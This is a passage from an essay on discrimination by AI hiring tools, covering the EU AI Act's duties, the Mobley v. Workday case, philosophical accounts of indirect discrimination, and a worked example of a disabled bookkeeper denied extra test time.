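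The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes software for screening and evaluating job applicants as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants they are using it. Those records would help show whom Workday's AI assessed, the question on which the company is now attacking the collective. The Act does not require any particular statistical criterion. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for hiring systems to December 2, 2027. A separate ban on software that infers people's emotions at work has applied since February 2025.

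### Is indirect discrimination a separate wrong?

If Duke Power had adopted its diploma rule in good faith, Eidelson would doubt that the company had discriminated, although he could still support a law against the rule. Title VII also treats intentional and indirect discrimination differently. Victims of either can seek remedies such as back pay and an order to stop the practice, but only victims of intentional discrimination can also claim compensation for distress and punitive damages.

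Moreau rejects a sharp moral division between direct and indirect discrimination, because a rule can subordinate people, restrict their deliberative freedom or deny them basic goods whether or not anyone intended it. She sees negligence in many cases of both kinds, since people who discriminate directly are often careless about others' interests rather than hostile to them. In Mobley v. Workday, some plaintiffs had left signs of their age off their applications, and Workday cited this as a reason not to treat them as a group. On Moreau's account, having to consider whether to hide one's age could itself be part of the wrong, as a loss of deliberative freedom.

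Moreau's account has trouble with effects nobody could have foreseen. An employer who buys a carefully tested tool and later finds a gap between groups has not been negligent so far, yet the law may already require a justification. Eidelson's worry that the account is too broad also applies here, since underfunded schools deny people basic goods too. Moreau could accept that the state wrongs those pupils, but then "discrimination" covers much of what others would simply call social injustice.

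Lippert-Rasmussen holds that indirect discrimination can be as bad as direct discrimination, because the harm matters more than the form of discrimination. But he has also argued that indirect discrimination is not necessarily unjust. A disadvantage in one area can be part of a fair overall distribution, and group averages conceal who within each group gains and loses. The age claim illustrates both points. People over 40 are on average wealthier than younger adults, and nearly everyone belongs to each group at some time, so a tool that favours the young might leave people roughly equal over their whole lives. Lippert-Rasmussen can still recognise the complaint of a 58-year-old who has lost her job and cannot find another, but its strength depends on how badly off she is, not on the impact ratio for her age group.

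Hellman's idea of compounding injustice explains *Griggs* better than either. North Carolina had given Black children an inferior education in segregated schools, and the diploma rule carried that injustice into their working lives. The idea explains the age claim much less well, because growing older is not an injustice. It also covers people whom discrimination law does not protect. If a man has a gap in his résumé because he was wrongly imprisoned, an employer who rejects him for the gap compounds that injustice, even if he belongs to no protected group. Compounding injustice therefore looks like a separate wrong that often accompanies indirect discrimination.

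On Eidelson's account, a gap in selection rates is at most evidence that someone gave a group's interests too little weight. If indirect discrimination is instead a wrong in its own right, consisting in an unjustified disadvantage, the gap can be part of that wrong. On either view, selection rates don't show whether the gap is justified, and courts in both America and Europe spend much of their effort on that question.

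### An applicant who needs more time

Disability claims fit group statistics least well. One of the Workday plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin dismissed the first version of her claim, which did not explain how software could detect either condition. HR Dive (2026) reports that the new version cites medical leave and interruptions in employment. That was enough for the claim to proceed in June, though nobody has proved that Workday's tools use such information.

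Comparing disabled applicants with all other applicants might not reveal discrimination. Suppose software penalises career gaps. Many disabled people have never taken long medical leave, and many people with gaps were raising children or looking for work. Disability also includes conditions as different as deafness, diabetes, depression and missing limbs. Software that scores speech in a video interview may penalise people who stammer without affecting wheelchair users. Analysing each condition separately leaves very small groups, and many applicants prefer not to disclose a condition.

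Suppose an employer uses software to screen applicants for a bookkeeping job. Applicants get 20 minutes to solve up to 40 bookkeeping problems, and the software recommends everyone who solves at least 24.

| | Applicants | Recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 950 | 475 | 50% |
| Disabled, condition does not slow reading or typing | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Disabled, condition slows reading or typing | 10 | 2 | 20% |
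| All disabled applicants | 50 | 24 | 48% |

The impact ratio for disabled applicants is 0.48/0.50, or 0.96, which would reassure most auditors. But for the ten people whose conditions slow them down, it is 0.40. Because that group is so small, the gap falls just short of statistical significance on the test that Bommasani and colleagues used (z of about 1.9).

One of the ten is an experienced bookkeeper with a tremor in her hands. She types slowly, so she reaches only 20 of the problems, but she solves them all. With ten more minutes she would probably solve about 30. The job is preparing monthly accounts, where a few extra minutes make no difference. She asks for extra time, and the employer refuses because everyone must take the same test.

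The employer has wronged her because the test measured her typing when it was supposed to measure her bookkeeping. Her complaint does not depend on how other disabled people did. If the employer equalised the selection rates by recommending one more disabled applicant, perhaps a wheelchair user who solved 23 problems, she would be no better off. A check modelled on the résumé experiments would not help her either, because the software would give anyone else with her answers the same result, and she objects to that identical treatment.

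The Americans with Disabilities Act partly reflects this. It requires reasonable accommodation of an applicant's known limitations unless that would cause the employer undue hardship. It also restricts tests that screen out "an individual with a disability", not only those that screen out a group. EU law requires reasonable accommodation too. Although US law has banned race-norming since 1991, disability law can require an employer to change the test itself for one person.

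Accommodation has limits. If the job were to take emergency calls and type the details while the caller was speaking, speed would be a qualification, and a test with extra time wouldn't show whether she could do the work. Other applicants might object that they too would have scored higher with ten more minutes. That is a reasonable objection to the time limit, but not to her request. If speed doesn't matter for the job, the employer could give everyone 30 minutes or more. This would also help slow but accurate applicants who have no diagnosis, and nobody would have to reveal a tremor to get the time. A blind applicant would still need a version of the test that worked with her screen reader.
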